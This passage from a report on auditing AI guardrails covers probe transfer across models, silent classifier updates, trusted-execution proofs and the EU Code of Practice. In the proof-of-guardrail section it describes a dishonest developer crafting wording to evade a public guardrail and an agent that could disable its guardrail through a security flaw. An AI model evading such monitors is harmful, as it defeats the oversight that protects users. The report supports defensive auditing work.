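In real models, a property such as harmfulness is usually spread over many activations, so it corresponds to a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. The average AUROC was 0.50 on safety tasks and 0.48 on trivia, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Mitra (2026) also compared probes across model families in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, but announced in November 2026 that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported.

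### When the new model is a version of the old one

The evidence is more likely to carry over when the new model is derived from the old one. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models. Each had two successors, a chat version from the same developer and a version trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The training data was XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that use similarly alarming words (such as "kill a Python process").

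In the successors, the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed only by between −0.011 and +0.027. In a simple geometric model, the old probe keeps a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, so it would keep 87% after a 30-degree rotation. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98%.

The error rates were less stable. On a second set, made up of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% with the base models and 38% to 68% with the reasoning models. AUROC on that set barely fell in any of the four families, because it depends only on how the probe ranks the texts. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. A developer who reuses a probe therefore has to check its threshold as well as its AUROC.

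*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports much bigger losses. Duan trained probes for four properties on two models, changed the models in 12 ways and tested the unchanged probes in 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and training sample. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70.

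The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Duan's most stable probe, with large losses in only 8% of cases, used the same XSTest prompts as Tsatsos. The least stable one detected personal information and had large losses in 57% of cases. So if a probe for harmful requests still works after an update, a developer can't assume that a privacy probe will too.

Even ordinary XSTest probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 of AUROC on average when Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models on a few hundred examples of refusals and helpful answers. Duan found smaller losses while monitoring the same six layers and using the same kinds of fine-tuning, so neither explains the difference. Duan's figure of 8% also covers quantization and fine-tuning for purposes other than refusals, which may explain part of it, but a developer would have trouble predicting the loss from either study.

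Duan also repaired the old probes without labelled data, by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this regained at least half of the lost AUROC, and typically much more. The probes for personal information, for example, returned to about 0.86, close to their original level. New probes trained on the updated models also recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the information rather than erased it.

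### Relative representations

Bakker and Louizos of Qualcomm propose a method that can transfer a probe to an unrelated model without fitting a map for each pair of models. The method represents a text by how close its activations are to those of a shared set of reference texts, called anchors.

1. Pick the anchors from the training data (300 for trivia and mathematics, 600 for safety) and run them through the first model.
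2. For each anchor, join the activations from all layers into one long list. For Llama 3.1 8B, this list has 131,072 numbers.
3. Make the same kind of list for each text to be monitored, and compute the angle between it and every anchor's list. For lists u and v, the angle is arccos(u·v / (|u||v|)).
4. Train a linear probe on these angles, using labelled examples from the first model, and then freeze it.
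5. Run the same anchors through the new model, compute the angles for each new text in the same way, and apply the frozen probe.

Each text yields 300 or 600 angles, whatever the model's size. Using all the layers also avoids having to match layers between models.

The method is like describing a town by its distances to 300 known cities instead of its map coordinates. Rotating the map changes the coordinates but not the distances. Similarly, reordering or rotating all of a model's activations doesn't change the angles, so the method would completely fix the three-number example. Real models differ in more complicated ways, and only experiments can show how much of the pattern they share.

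The experiments covered six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families for trivia and safety, and four models, including OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 3 12B, for mathematics. The trivia probes predicted which option a model would choose or which option was correct. The safety probes predicted whether Llama Guard 3 would call the model's answer unsafe. The mathematics probes used the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether its final answer would be correct.

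The table gives average AUROC, with the trivia and safety figures averaged over their datasets.

| What the probe predicts | Trained on the same model | Transferred, average source | Transferred, selected source | Above-chance AUROC kept, selected source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option the model will choose | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 99% |
| Correct option | 0.937 | 0.887 | 0.896 | 91% |
| Unsafe answer | 0.912 | 0.814 | 0.850 | 85% |
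| Correct mathematics solution | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 | 88% |

The last column counts only the part of AUROC above 0.5. A safety probe that scores 0.95 on its own model is 0.45 above chance. If it keeps 85% of that, it scores 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.45, or about 0.88, on the new model.

This figure of at least 85% depends on choosing the source well. Bakker and Louizos tested each candidate probe on the other available models and transferred the one that did best. A vendor that has built its probe on only one model can't do this. With an average source, safety probes kept about 76%, and the probe in the example would score 0.84.

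The loss also looks larger when measured in error rates. At a 10% false alarm rate, the miss rate after transfer rose from 18% to about 37% on the BeaverTails safety dataset, even with a selected source, and from 34% to 47% on the other safety dataset, Toxic-chat. Errors could be worse in practice, because this measure sets the threshold using labelled results from the new model, which a developer reusing a probe may not have. Llama Guard 3 supplied the labels, so the safety figures measure agreement with that guard, including its mistakes.

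The method also helped when Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned the two Qwen models. On the 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary probes lost 0.05 to 0.08 of AUROC, while anchored probes lost at most 0.012. But these anchored probes combined six layers, and each ordinary probe used only one. Single-layer anchored probes did worse than ordinary ones on that model, so much of the benefit may come from combining layers.

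*Rift* (2026) also reports successful transfer, with a deception probe that uses a similar relative description and averages an AUROC of 0.933 across pairs of model families. The result is partly confounded by prompt structure, so some of the apparent transfer may come from how the experimenters asked for lies.

### Why an average can't certify one pair

Results for individual pairs of models can be far from the average, which matters because a developer switches from one particular model to another. On BeaverTails, an anchored probe moved from Llama 3.1 8B to Mistral 7B scored 0.83. A probe moved in the opposite direction scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Probes built on Mistral also transferred poorly to most of the other models, although probes from those models worked well on Mistral.

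Probes can also fail to transfer when the property is readable in the new model's activations. Mathematics probes moved to OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.52, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.79. But the transferred trivia probes for the correct option averaged 0.94 on GPT-OSS. Good transfer on one task is therefore weak evidence of good transfer on another, even for the same new model.

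Safety probes also did poorly on GPT-OSS, scoring 0.58 on BeaverTails and 0.67 on Toxic-chat. The BeaverTails figure is very uncertain because only 1.5% of the model's answers were unsafe, or about three in a test set of 200, and a probe is hard to test with so few examples.

Probes often fail to transfer when the new model is weak at the task. On multiple-choice questions, probes moved from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to a 70-billion one scored 0.95, nearly as high as the larger model's own probe, but those moved the other way scored 0.51. A developer switching to a smaller, cheaper model should be especially cautious. But checking whether a model is weak at a task also requires labelled questions.

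Bakker and Louizos looked for a way to predict poor probe transfer without labels. They measured how similarly two models arrange the anchors and compared this with how well probes transferred between them. The correlations were only 0.15 to 0.27, and on Toxic-chat there was essentially none. They conclude that no reliable label-free measure exists yet for a single transfer. Duan can predict fairly well which probes will degrade most after an update to the same model, but recommends using these predictions only to decide what to test first.

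### A check with labelled data

An auditor with access to the new model's activations can easily test the old probe on the new model. Suppose the online shop has 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts with reliable labels. The auditor runs them through the new model, applies the old probe at its old threshold and counts the errors. A measured miss rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, and a false alarm rate of 1% would have one of about 0.6 points.

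The auditor should also train a new probe on some of the prompts and compare it with the old probe on the rest. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes such a comparison, with a paired bootstrap to measure the uncertainty. The auditor repeatedly draws a random sample of the test items, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference in performance between the two probes for each sample. If the old probe is worse in nearly every sample, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

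| Old probe on the new model | New probe on the new model | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks texts well, acceptable errors | Similar | Keep the old probe |
| Ranks texts well, too many errors at the old threshold | Similar | Reset the threshold and test again on other prompts |
| Ranks texts poorly | Ranks them well | Replace or realign the old probe |
| Ranks texts poorly | Ranks them poorly | Try another layer or a different kind of guardrail |

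The amount of work depends on what the labels describe. If the probe detects harmful prompts, the old labels remain valid, and the auditor only has to run the prompts through the new model. If the probe predicts whether the model's own answer will be unsafe, the new model has to generate new answers and someone has to label them.

The labelled prompts used for this check can also train a replacement probe, which weakens the case for reusing the old one. Tsatsos needed only 450 prompts, and the new probes beat the transferred ones on all eight successor models, by 0.006 to 0.033. Reuse saves the most work when a developer has no labelled data, but then nobody can tell whether the probe still works. Reuse seems most useful as a stopgap between a model's release and the first labelled test.

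### The need for internal access

A text filter needs only the text, but a probe has to run where the model runs. If the shop hosts a model with downloadable weights, it can install a vendor's probe and let an auditor examine it. If the shop uses a model through an API, it normally receives only text, so the company that runs the model would have to install the probe.

An auditor of a probe likewise needs access to the model's activations, or a company willing to compute the scores. Besides the probe's weights, the auditor needs to know the layer it reads, the tokens it averages over, its threshold and the exact version of the model, including any fine-tuning or quantization. For an anchored probe, the auditor also needs the anchor texts.

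Relative representations could reduce how much the model's owner has to reveal. Bakker and Louizos suggest that a developer could build a probe on an accessible model and apply it locally to a restricted one, without the owner sharing the model or its data. The owner could run the anchors and the auditor's labelled prompts through the restricted model and return only the scores. The auditor would still have to trust that the scores came from the model that customers use.

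An auditor without internal access can still run a system test with the probe on and off, if the company allows it. But if the probe prevented little harm, the auditor couldn't tell whether it was misreading the new model, had the wrong threshold, or couldn't detect the property in that model at all.

Before arranging internal access, a developer should find out whether the probe is better than a text filter. Tsatsos compared the probes with a simple classifier that looks only at short sequences of characters. On XSTest, where alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher. On the second set of prompts, the advantage was 0.20 for the largest model but only 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the advantage is only 0.03, a developer that changes models often would probably do better with a text filter.

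## Whether the guardrail in use is the one that was audited

The rules given earlier for reusing old results with a text filter assume that the filter hasn't changed. But a developer can change it by editing one line of a settings file, and a vendor can change it without telling anyone. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as any change to a running AI system that materially affects what users experience and that the company doesn't disclose. An undisclosed change to a safety classifier counts, even if the underlying model's weights stay the same.

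### What an audit has to pin down

An audit result applies to one configuration. To check later whether that configuration is still running, an auditor needs a record of at least six things.

| Part of the configuration | What to record | How it can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail's weights | A hash of the file, or the vendor's exact version number | A hosted service puts a new model behind the same name |
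| Policy text | The full wording, and how the software presents it to the guardrail | Staff reword a rule to fix one case and affect others |
| Thresholds | The cut-off for each category, and whether a hit blocks or only flags | A vendor update shifts the scores while the cut-off stays put |
| Place in the request path | Every route to the model, and the texts the guardrail receives on each | A new app or interface bypasses the guardrail |
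| Behaviour on failure | What happens after a timeout, an error or an unreadable verdict | Nobody sees the difference until something breaks |
| Underlying model | The exact version, including fine-tuning and quantization | The provider points an old name at a new model |

If the developer downloads the guardrail, its weights are easy to pin down, because changing any part of a file changes its hash. A hosted guardrail is harder to pin down. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, give the example of OpenAI's free moderation service, which developers can call only by a name that points to the latest version. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses the term "product drift" for cases in which a provider replaces or removes the model behind an identifier. According to the paper, providers announce such changes, if at all, in documentation that they can edit at any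 time.

It is easy to overlook what a product does when its guardrail doesn't reply. Copilot Studio, for example, lets a tool call through if the security service hasn't replied within one second. A service that slows from 0.8 to 1.2 seconds therefore stops protecting the product, although its error rates in a component test would be the same as before. An auditor can check whether a product lets requests through in this way by disconnecting the guardrail in a test copy and sending a few requests.

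### The same guardrail under different policies

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the accuracy of guards that take a written policy depends on that policy. It used 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies. The easiest policies have about 16 rules that the guard can judge one by one. The middle ones have about 29 rules, some of which are exceptions to others or apply only under certain conditions. The hardest have about 33 rules written in invented concepts, so the guard can't rely on what it learned in training.

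The table gives the share of conversations for which the guard listed every rule the conversation broke and no others.

| Guard and method | Separate rules | Rules with exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
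| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

This measure is harsh, especially for longer policies. If its mistakes are independent, a guard that gets 38.6% of lists right on 16 rules judges about 94% of individual rules correctly, and at that accuracy would get about 18% of lists right on 29 rules. OpenAI's guard got 2.0%, so the exceptions and conditions probably caused most of its errors.

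A certificate that names GPT-OSS-Safeguard but not the policy it was tested with is nearly useless. An online shop's rules, for example, are full of exceptions (opened goods can't be returned unless they are faulty, and faulty goods can't be returned if the customer broke them), and a good result on a list of separate rules would not reliably predict how well the model applies them.

How the software queries the guard also affects its score. When the testers asked the same guard about one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions and conditions already sorted out, its score on the middle policies rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. The weights and rules were unchanged. But a shop that wanted this improvement would need about 29 calls to the guard per conversation, and someone would have to sort out the exceptions.

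The percentages are rough because language models wrote the conversations and policies and decided the labels by majority vote, though human experts agreed with the labels on over 90% of the samples they reviewed. The average conversation also breaks five to seven rules, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how often a guard would block a harmless conversation.

### The Perspective API

The Perspective API is an unusually well-documented case of an outside guardrail that changed while people were relying on it and is now being discontinued. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 as a free service that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. According to Hartmann and colleagues, publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. They also found 241 research papers that use or study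 it, including 61 that used it to help evaluate language models and 29 that used it to remove toxic text from training data.

Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, which was reasonable because insults and coded language change. But users couldn't stay on an old version and had no changelog. Jigsaw announced updates only in an online group, and warned that it couldn't announce every one.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by running RealToxicityPrompts through the service again. This dataset of about 100,000 prompts was released with Perspective scores in 2020. By February 2023, the number of prompts scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. (The team reports a 49% fall, but these counts give 46%.) Around 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved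 the other way.

A newspaper that blocked everything scoring above 0.5 would thus have blocked only slightly more than half as many of these prompts in 2023 as in 2020, without changing its settings. The new scores may well have been better, since an early version rated "I am a gay man" as toxic and fewer blocks could mean fewer false alarms. Still, an error rate measured in 2020 would apply to a version of the filter that the newspaper was no longer using.

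The updates also affected comparisons between language models. HELM is a benchmark whose maintainers keep adding new models, and it stored each model's toxicity result from the time of testing. HELM was only about six months old when Pozzobon's team rescored the same outputs from 37 models, but 13 results changed, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. An auditor who compares last year's system test with this year's has the same problem if a hosted classifier graded the answers both times.

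These scores also supplied 85% of the labels in the 14-guard comparison described earlier. About 50,000 texts in RealToxicityPrompts (each a prompt with its continuation) scored above 0.5 in 2020, and about 25,000 did in 2023. The comparison probably used the scores published with the dataset. If so, a later version of Perspective would label many of its "unsafe" texts safe.

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and the company will not directly help users move to a replacement. Discourse, which makes forum software, had a plugin that connected forums to Perspective. On Discourse's *Google Perspective API* page, staff now recommend switching to the company's own plugin, which uses general language models.

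A forum that makes this switch can't keep its old threshold, because a Perspective score of 0.7 has no fixed equivalent in another system. It can run both filters on the same stored comments, find the setting at which the new one blocks a similar share, and have someone read the comments that only one of them blocks. But it has to collect Perspective's scores for its own comments before the service closes. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, which will help researchers compare successors with Perspective, but a forum won't learn much about its own users from them.

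Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Jigsaw's model to have a fixed version that researchers can cite, but they find no available classifier that has both this and a clear definition of what it measures. They object that developers version Llama Guard's policy prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw versioned its model. A developer can easily fix this by storing the prompt with the hash of the weights, but if the guardrail is hosted, the developer can only try to detect changes.

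One way to check whether the guardrail has changed since the audit is to keep a control set of texts and rescore it regularly, adapting a recommendation that Pozzobon and colleagues make to benchmark maintainers. If an update changes 1% of verdicts on texts like these, a set of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one changed verdict. Texts that score close to the threshold are the most likely to reveal a change. The method works only if the guardrail normally gives the same verdict on the same text.

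### Proof that a guardrail ran

A control set helps the developer, but users still have to trust the developer's claim that any guardrail is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can prove to a user that a particular open-source guardrail ran for a particular answer. The method relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can sign statements about what it is running.

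1. The developer puts the guardrail and its settings into a wrapper program and publishes the code. All messages to and from the agent pass through this program.
2. The hardware loads the program into the protected area and computes a hash of it.
3. The developer loads the agent, whose instructions stay secret and are not part of the hash.
4. A user sends a message, and the program runs the agent under the guardrail to produce an answer.
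5. The hardware signs a record that contains the program's hash and a second hash covering the message and the answer.
6. The user checks the signature with the hardware platform's public key, then recomputes both hashes from the published code and the conversation to see whether they match.

The team tried this on Amazon's cloud with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 as the underlying model. They simulated tampering by changing the guardrail's code ten times, the signed record 100 times and the answer 100 times. The user's check caught every change.

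Inside the protected area, a Llama Guard 3 check took 547 milliseconds, compared with 421 outside it, and generating an answer took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. A slower guardrail that checks facts through web searches took 28% longer inside than outside. Signing added about 0.1 seconds. The whole process for a chat protected by Llama Guard took roughly 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5, a delay most users would tolerate.

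The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one at $0.0104. The difference is only about $130 a month for one machine running continuously.

In this experiment, the proof covered only some of the six parts of the configuration. The published code fixes the policy text, the thresholds, the guardrail's position and what happens when it fails. But the program reached both Llama Guard and GPT-5.1 through outside APIs, so the user can confirm that it called the stated services, but not which weights produced the responses. To cover the guardrail's weights, the developer would have to run the guard model inside the protected area, on a much larger machine.

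Jin and colleagues stress that a valid proof isn't evidence of safety. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe items in their test texts, and an answer containing any of the unsafe items it missed could still have carried a valid signature.

Because the guardrail's code has to be public, a dishonest developer can also privately search for wording that gets past it and build that wording into the secret agent. A financial news agent could mislead its users this way while offering proof of its guardrail to anyone who asks. If the wrapper program has a security flaw, the agent might switch off the guardrail from inside. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest accepting only agents that consist of prompts, without executable code.

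Each proof also covers only one answer. If the online shop's phone app bypasses the guardrail, the app's answers will come without proofs, and few customers will notice. An auditor should therefore check what share of all answers has a valid proof. For a closed guardrail, an auditor could inspect the program privately and publish its hash, but users would then have to trust the auditor, which Jin and colleagues set out to avoid.

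### Checking verdicts on traffic that nobody may read

A guardrail that hasn't changed can still perform worse when the traffic changes. Labeling a sample of live requests is the usual way to detect this, but many companies promise customers that no person will read their requests. In *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), three Microsoft researchers propose using a second model to estimate whether each of the guardrail's verdicts is right. The second model needs only the text and the verdict, so it also works with a closed guardrail.

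The developer builds an estimator by running the guardrail on texts with known labels, marking each verdict right or wrong, and training the estimator to predict those marks. The team used 13 datasets, leaving out one each time to simulate unfamiliar traffic, and treated three open guardrails as if they were closed.

| Guardrail | Verdicts that were right | Best estimator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
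| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 69% | 83% |

An estimator that assumes every verdict is correct would have the accuracy shown in the middle column, so the gain over that baseline ranges from 11 to 26 points. In each case, the best estimator was GPT-5.4 with instructions and ten labelled examples.

Each guardrail had its own estimator because guardrails make different mistakes on the same texts. Granite missed 59% of harmful items and Qwen3Guard 46%, so a "safe" verdict from Granite deserves less trust. An update may also change which mistakes a guardrail makes, so the developer should rebuild the estimator after each one, but may not know when to do so if the vendor doesn't announce updates.

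These gains are less impressive as auditing than they look. There are only two possible verdicts, so a developer could reverse every verdict the estimator calls wrong and get a guardrail exactly as accurate as the estimator. The 84% therefore mostly reflects that GPT-5.4 is better at this task than a small Granite model. The gains were also uneven, since with Qwen3Guard the GPT-5.4 estimators beat simply trusting the guardrail on only six to eight of the 13 datasets.

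An operator can't use the estimators to work out a guardrail's overall accuracy either. Even the best of those that give a probability was off by about 20 percentage points on average, so a guardrail that appears to be right 85% of the time might be right only 65% of the time. The estimators are better at ranking verdicts. The team could keep the highest-scoring 38% to 52% of verdicts at an error rate of 15%, compared with an error rate of 33% to 44% across all verdicts. Faulkner and colleagues suggest accepting these high-scoring verdicts automatically and sending the doubtful ones to a stronger automated check.

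The strictest privacy rules forbid even machines from reading the text. In tests, an estimator that receives only a scrambled numerical representation of each text was at most three points more accurate than trusting every verdict.

### When a change calls for a new audit

Repeating a whole audit after every edit would be far too expensive, so the developer needs rules for what to repeat. A useful first measure comes from *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing language-model systems. It is the share of requests whose outcome changes between two versions:

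D = P(old outcome ≠ new outcome)

An outcome is, for example, "answer", "refuse" or "pass to a person", and the developer estimates D on a stored set of requests. For Perspective, with "toxic" and "non-toxic" as the outcomes, D was about 10% between 2020 and 2023. The new outcomes may be better, so a value above zero isn't necessarily a failure, but someone should read the requests whose outcomes changed. D also misses changes within an outcome, such as when both versions answer a request but only the new answer is harmful, so the developer has to grade the answers as well.

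The following rules are a proposal, not an established standard.

| What changed | Least that the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Guardrail version, whether announced or detected | Repeat the component test, then test with the current model |
| Policy text | Test the edited rule and every rule that refers to it, under the old and new wording |
| Threshold | Recalculate both error rates from stored scores |
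| Route, app or failure setting | Send test requests along every route, with the guardrail working and with it cut off |
| Underlying model | Renew the results that depend on the model |
| Users' requests | Label a fresh sample, with extra items of any new kind |
| Nothing known | Repeat the main tests on a fixed date |

When two things change together, the developer should test each change separately first. *AI Assurance* (2026) treats a simultaneous change of model and prompt as the riskiest case. In its example of a quiet update, a travel assistant that has always followed an instruction to list non-stop flights first begins to ignore it occasionally. The software reports no error, and weeks pass before anyone connects the complaints with the update. Monitoring that covers only errors and delays would miss this, so the tests have to run continuously as well as at each release.

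A single overall measure can also miss changes in traffic, as *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on the moderation of toxic comments, finds. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, attackers could replace all their methods and 99.9% of the traffic would look the same. The paper recommends separate monitors for harmful content, uncertain verdicts and likely misses.

For deliberate changes by the developer, *Persona Guardrail* describes a cautious procedure. Staff edit a copy of the policy and test it on clear-cut cases, attacks and a sample of live traffic. The new policy then runs in shadow mode, where its verdicts on real requests do not affect users, and afterwards takes effect for a limited part of the traffic. Shadow mode is especially useful because the developer can measure D on current requests before the change affects any customer.

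### The European Union's "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, contains an official rule for relying on the assessment of one model when releasing another. The rule is in the safety and security chapter, which concerns only what the European Commission describes as a small number of providers of the most advanced models. The text is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

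A company first needs a "safe reference model". The company must have fully assessed that model, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office, unless the model was on the market before the chapter came out. It also needs sufficient visibility into the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and must have no other reason to think the risks unacceptable.

A new model then counts as similarly safe or safer for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

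- The company foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is materially higher.

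For such a model, the company can skip the independent outside evaluation, the six-monthly report update and the public summary. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of model together, shows that the largest is safe, and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one.

A developer shouldn't use this rule to decide whether a guardrail's results carry over to a new model, because the second condition measures what a model can do, not how readily it complies with attacks. Vicuna is older than Llama 3 and would almost certainly score lower on general benchmarks, yet it answered far more of the jailbreak prompts in the earlier comparison. The rule makes more sense for the dangers the chapter is about, such as help with biological weapons, because a model that lacks the necessary knowledge can't provide it even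 if it complies with the request.

The rule applies to an outside supplier's safeguards only when a company covered by the chapter uses them on its own model. The chapter's examples of safety measures include input and output filters, regardless of who made them. The glossary also treats the same model with different safeguards as different versions. A company that replaced one vendor's filter with another's would therefore have to consider whether the change materially raised the risk. But the chapter assumes a company has enough visibility into any model it developed itself, and sets no separate condition for a closed filter the company can't inspect.

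The rule doesn't apply to the online shop, because the shop doesn't provide an advanced model and the chapter covers models, not the products that others build with them. The rule also doesn't apply to a guardrail vendor, unless the vendor provides an advanced model.

Other parts of the chapter would be more useful to the shop. Companies must state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their safety case would no longer hold. If they deliberately make a change that undermines it, they must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. An auditor could attach a similar list to the shop's results, including, for example, a new guardrail version, a new exception in the refund policy and any change of underlying model. The shop would have to retest before putting any of these into service.

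## Who is responsible when a developer builds in an outside guardrail

Retesting an outside guardrail after a change costs money, and it is often unclear which company has to do it, or which one pays for any resulting harm if nobody does. The classifier OpenAI released in November 2026 to detect images of child sexual abuse is a useful first example because several organisations share the work.

### OpenAI's classifier and Coop

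The classifier estimates how likely an image is to show child sexual abuse. Unlike a hash list, it can flag images that nobody has reported before. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), it can also indicate whether such an image may be AI-generated, and OpenAI offers it free to organisations it has vetted. NCMEC, which keeps the hash list described earlier, helped train and evaluate the classifier.

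An organisation can use the classifier through Coop, a free tool for reviewing flagged content. Coop comes from ROOST, a nonprofit that makes open-source safety software. If a small photo-editing app installs Coop, the tool sends each uploaded image to the classifier, which returns a risk score. The app chooses the score above which one of its own trained staff reviews the image. If the reviewer confirms that the image shows abuse, the app reports it to NCMEC through Coop.

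OpenAI therefore supplies a score, and the app's developer is responsible for nearly everything after that. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) treats setting thresholds and planning reviews as tasks for the organisation that installs the classifier. OpenAI approves only organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. It will not give the tool to individual developers who lack training in such reviews, according to UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*.

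The developer also takes on legal duties. US law requires online services to report apparent abuse material that they know about, but does not require them to search for it. A developer who starts searching will probably find some, and then has to report it.

The main test result comes from an early evaluation inside OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. The new classifier flagged 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool and found about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them showed abuse, the new one would flag 520, and about 100 of those would show abuse. Reviewers would look at about 420 wrongly flagged images instead of 900, which would spare them a lot of distressing work. But the comparison doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed.

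Three companies tested the classifier before its release. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video models, confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new abuse material. One in four cases flagged at invideo AI, which makes a video generator, led to a ban. SafetyKit, a content moderation company, found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations.

The first figure is precision for the highest scores only, the second depends on when invideo AI bans people, and the third is recall for one kind of image. None is a false alarm rate, so a new customer could not use them to work out how many reviewers to hire.

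The most worrying result is in the model card, which OpenAI (2026) published with the classifier to describe its training, tests and weaknesses. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main signal caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed 38.7% of the images tagged as Black, 2.5 to 4 times the miss rate for the other groups. ROOST adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

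Responsibility for this weakness is already hard to assign. The weakness probably comes from the training data or the training, which OpenAI and NCMEC control. But the app's developer can reduce misses by lowering the app's threshold, if it will pay for more reviewers.

No one outside OpenAI and its partners appears to have audited the classifier. Rodriguez and colleagues, who include Camille François of ROOST, comment on OpenAI's figures but ran no tests of their own. The model card includes a call for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun researching the accuracy of such tools. Its study should be more independent than any evaluation so far, although ROOST also helps distribute the classifier.

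An audit would be especially hard here when the underlying model changes. If the photo app's developer switches to a new image generator, it can't follow the usual advice to test the output check on a sample of the new model's harmful outputs, because making or keeping child sexual abuse images is a crime in most places. The developer can measure false alarms on harmless pictures and track the share of flags that reviewers confirm. To measure misses, it depends on OpenAI and on organisations such as NCMEC that may hold the material, which is a strong reason to specify in a contract who will run that test.

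### What the AI Act requires in writing

The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers and developers to put part of their arrangement in writing, but only for high-risk AI systems. These include systems that rank job applicants, and safety components of certain regulated products. The shop's refund assistant and an ordinary photo editor are almost certainly not high-risk.

Article 25(4) of the AI Act covers any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system. That list is broad enough to include a vendor's guardrail, whether the vendor sells it as a service or as a model. The supplier and the system's provider must have a written agreement that specifies, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art, the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The AI Act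 Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the wording as of 27 July 2026, after a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

A company can also become a provider without building anything. For example, an employer that uses a general-purpose assistant to rank applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under Article 25(2), the original supplier must then provide technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

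Article 25(4) exempts suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose AI models, public under a free and open-source licence. Coop is open-source software, so it would probably qualify. OpenAI's image classifier is free to use, but it would not qualify because customers can reach it only through OpenAI's API.

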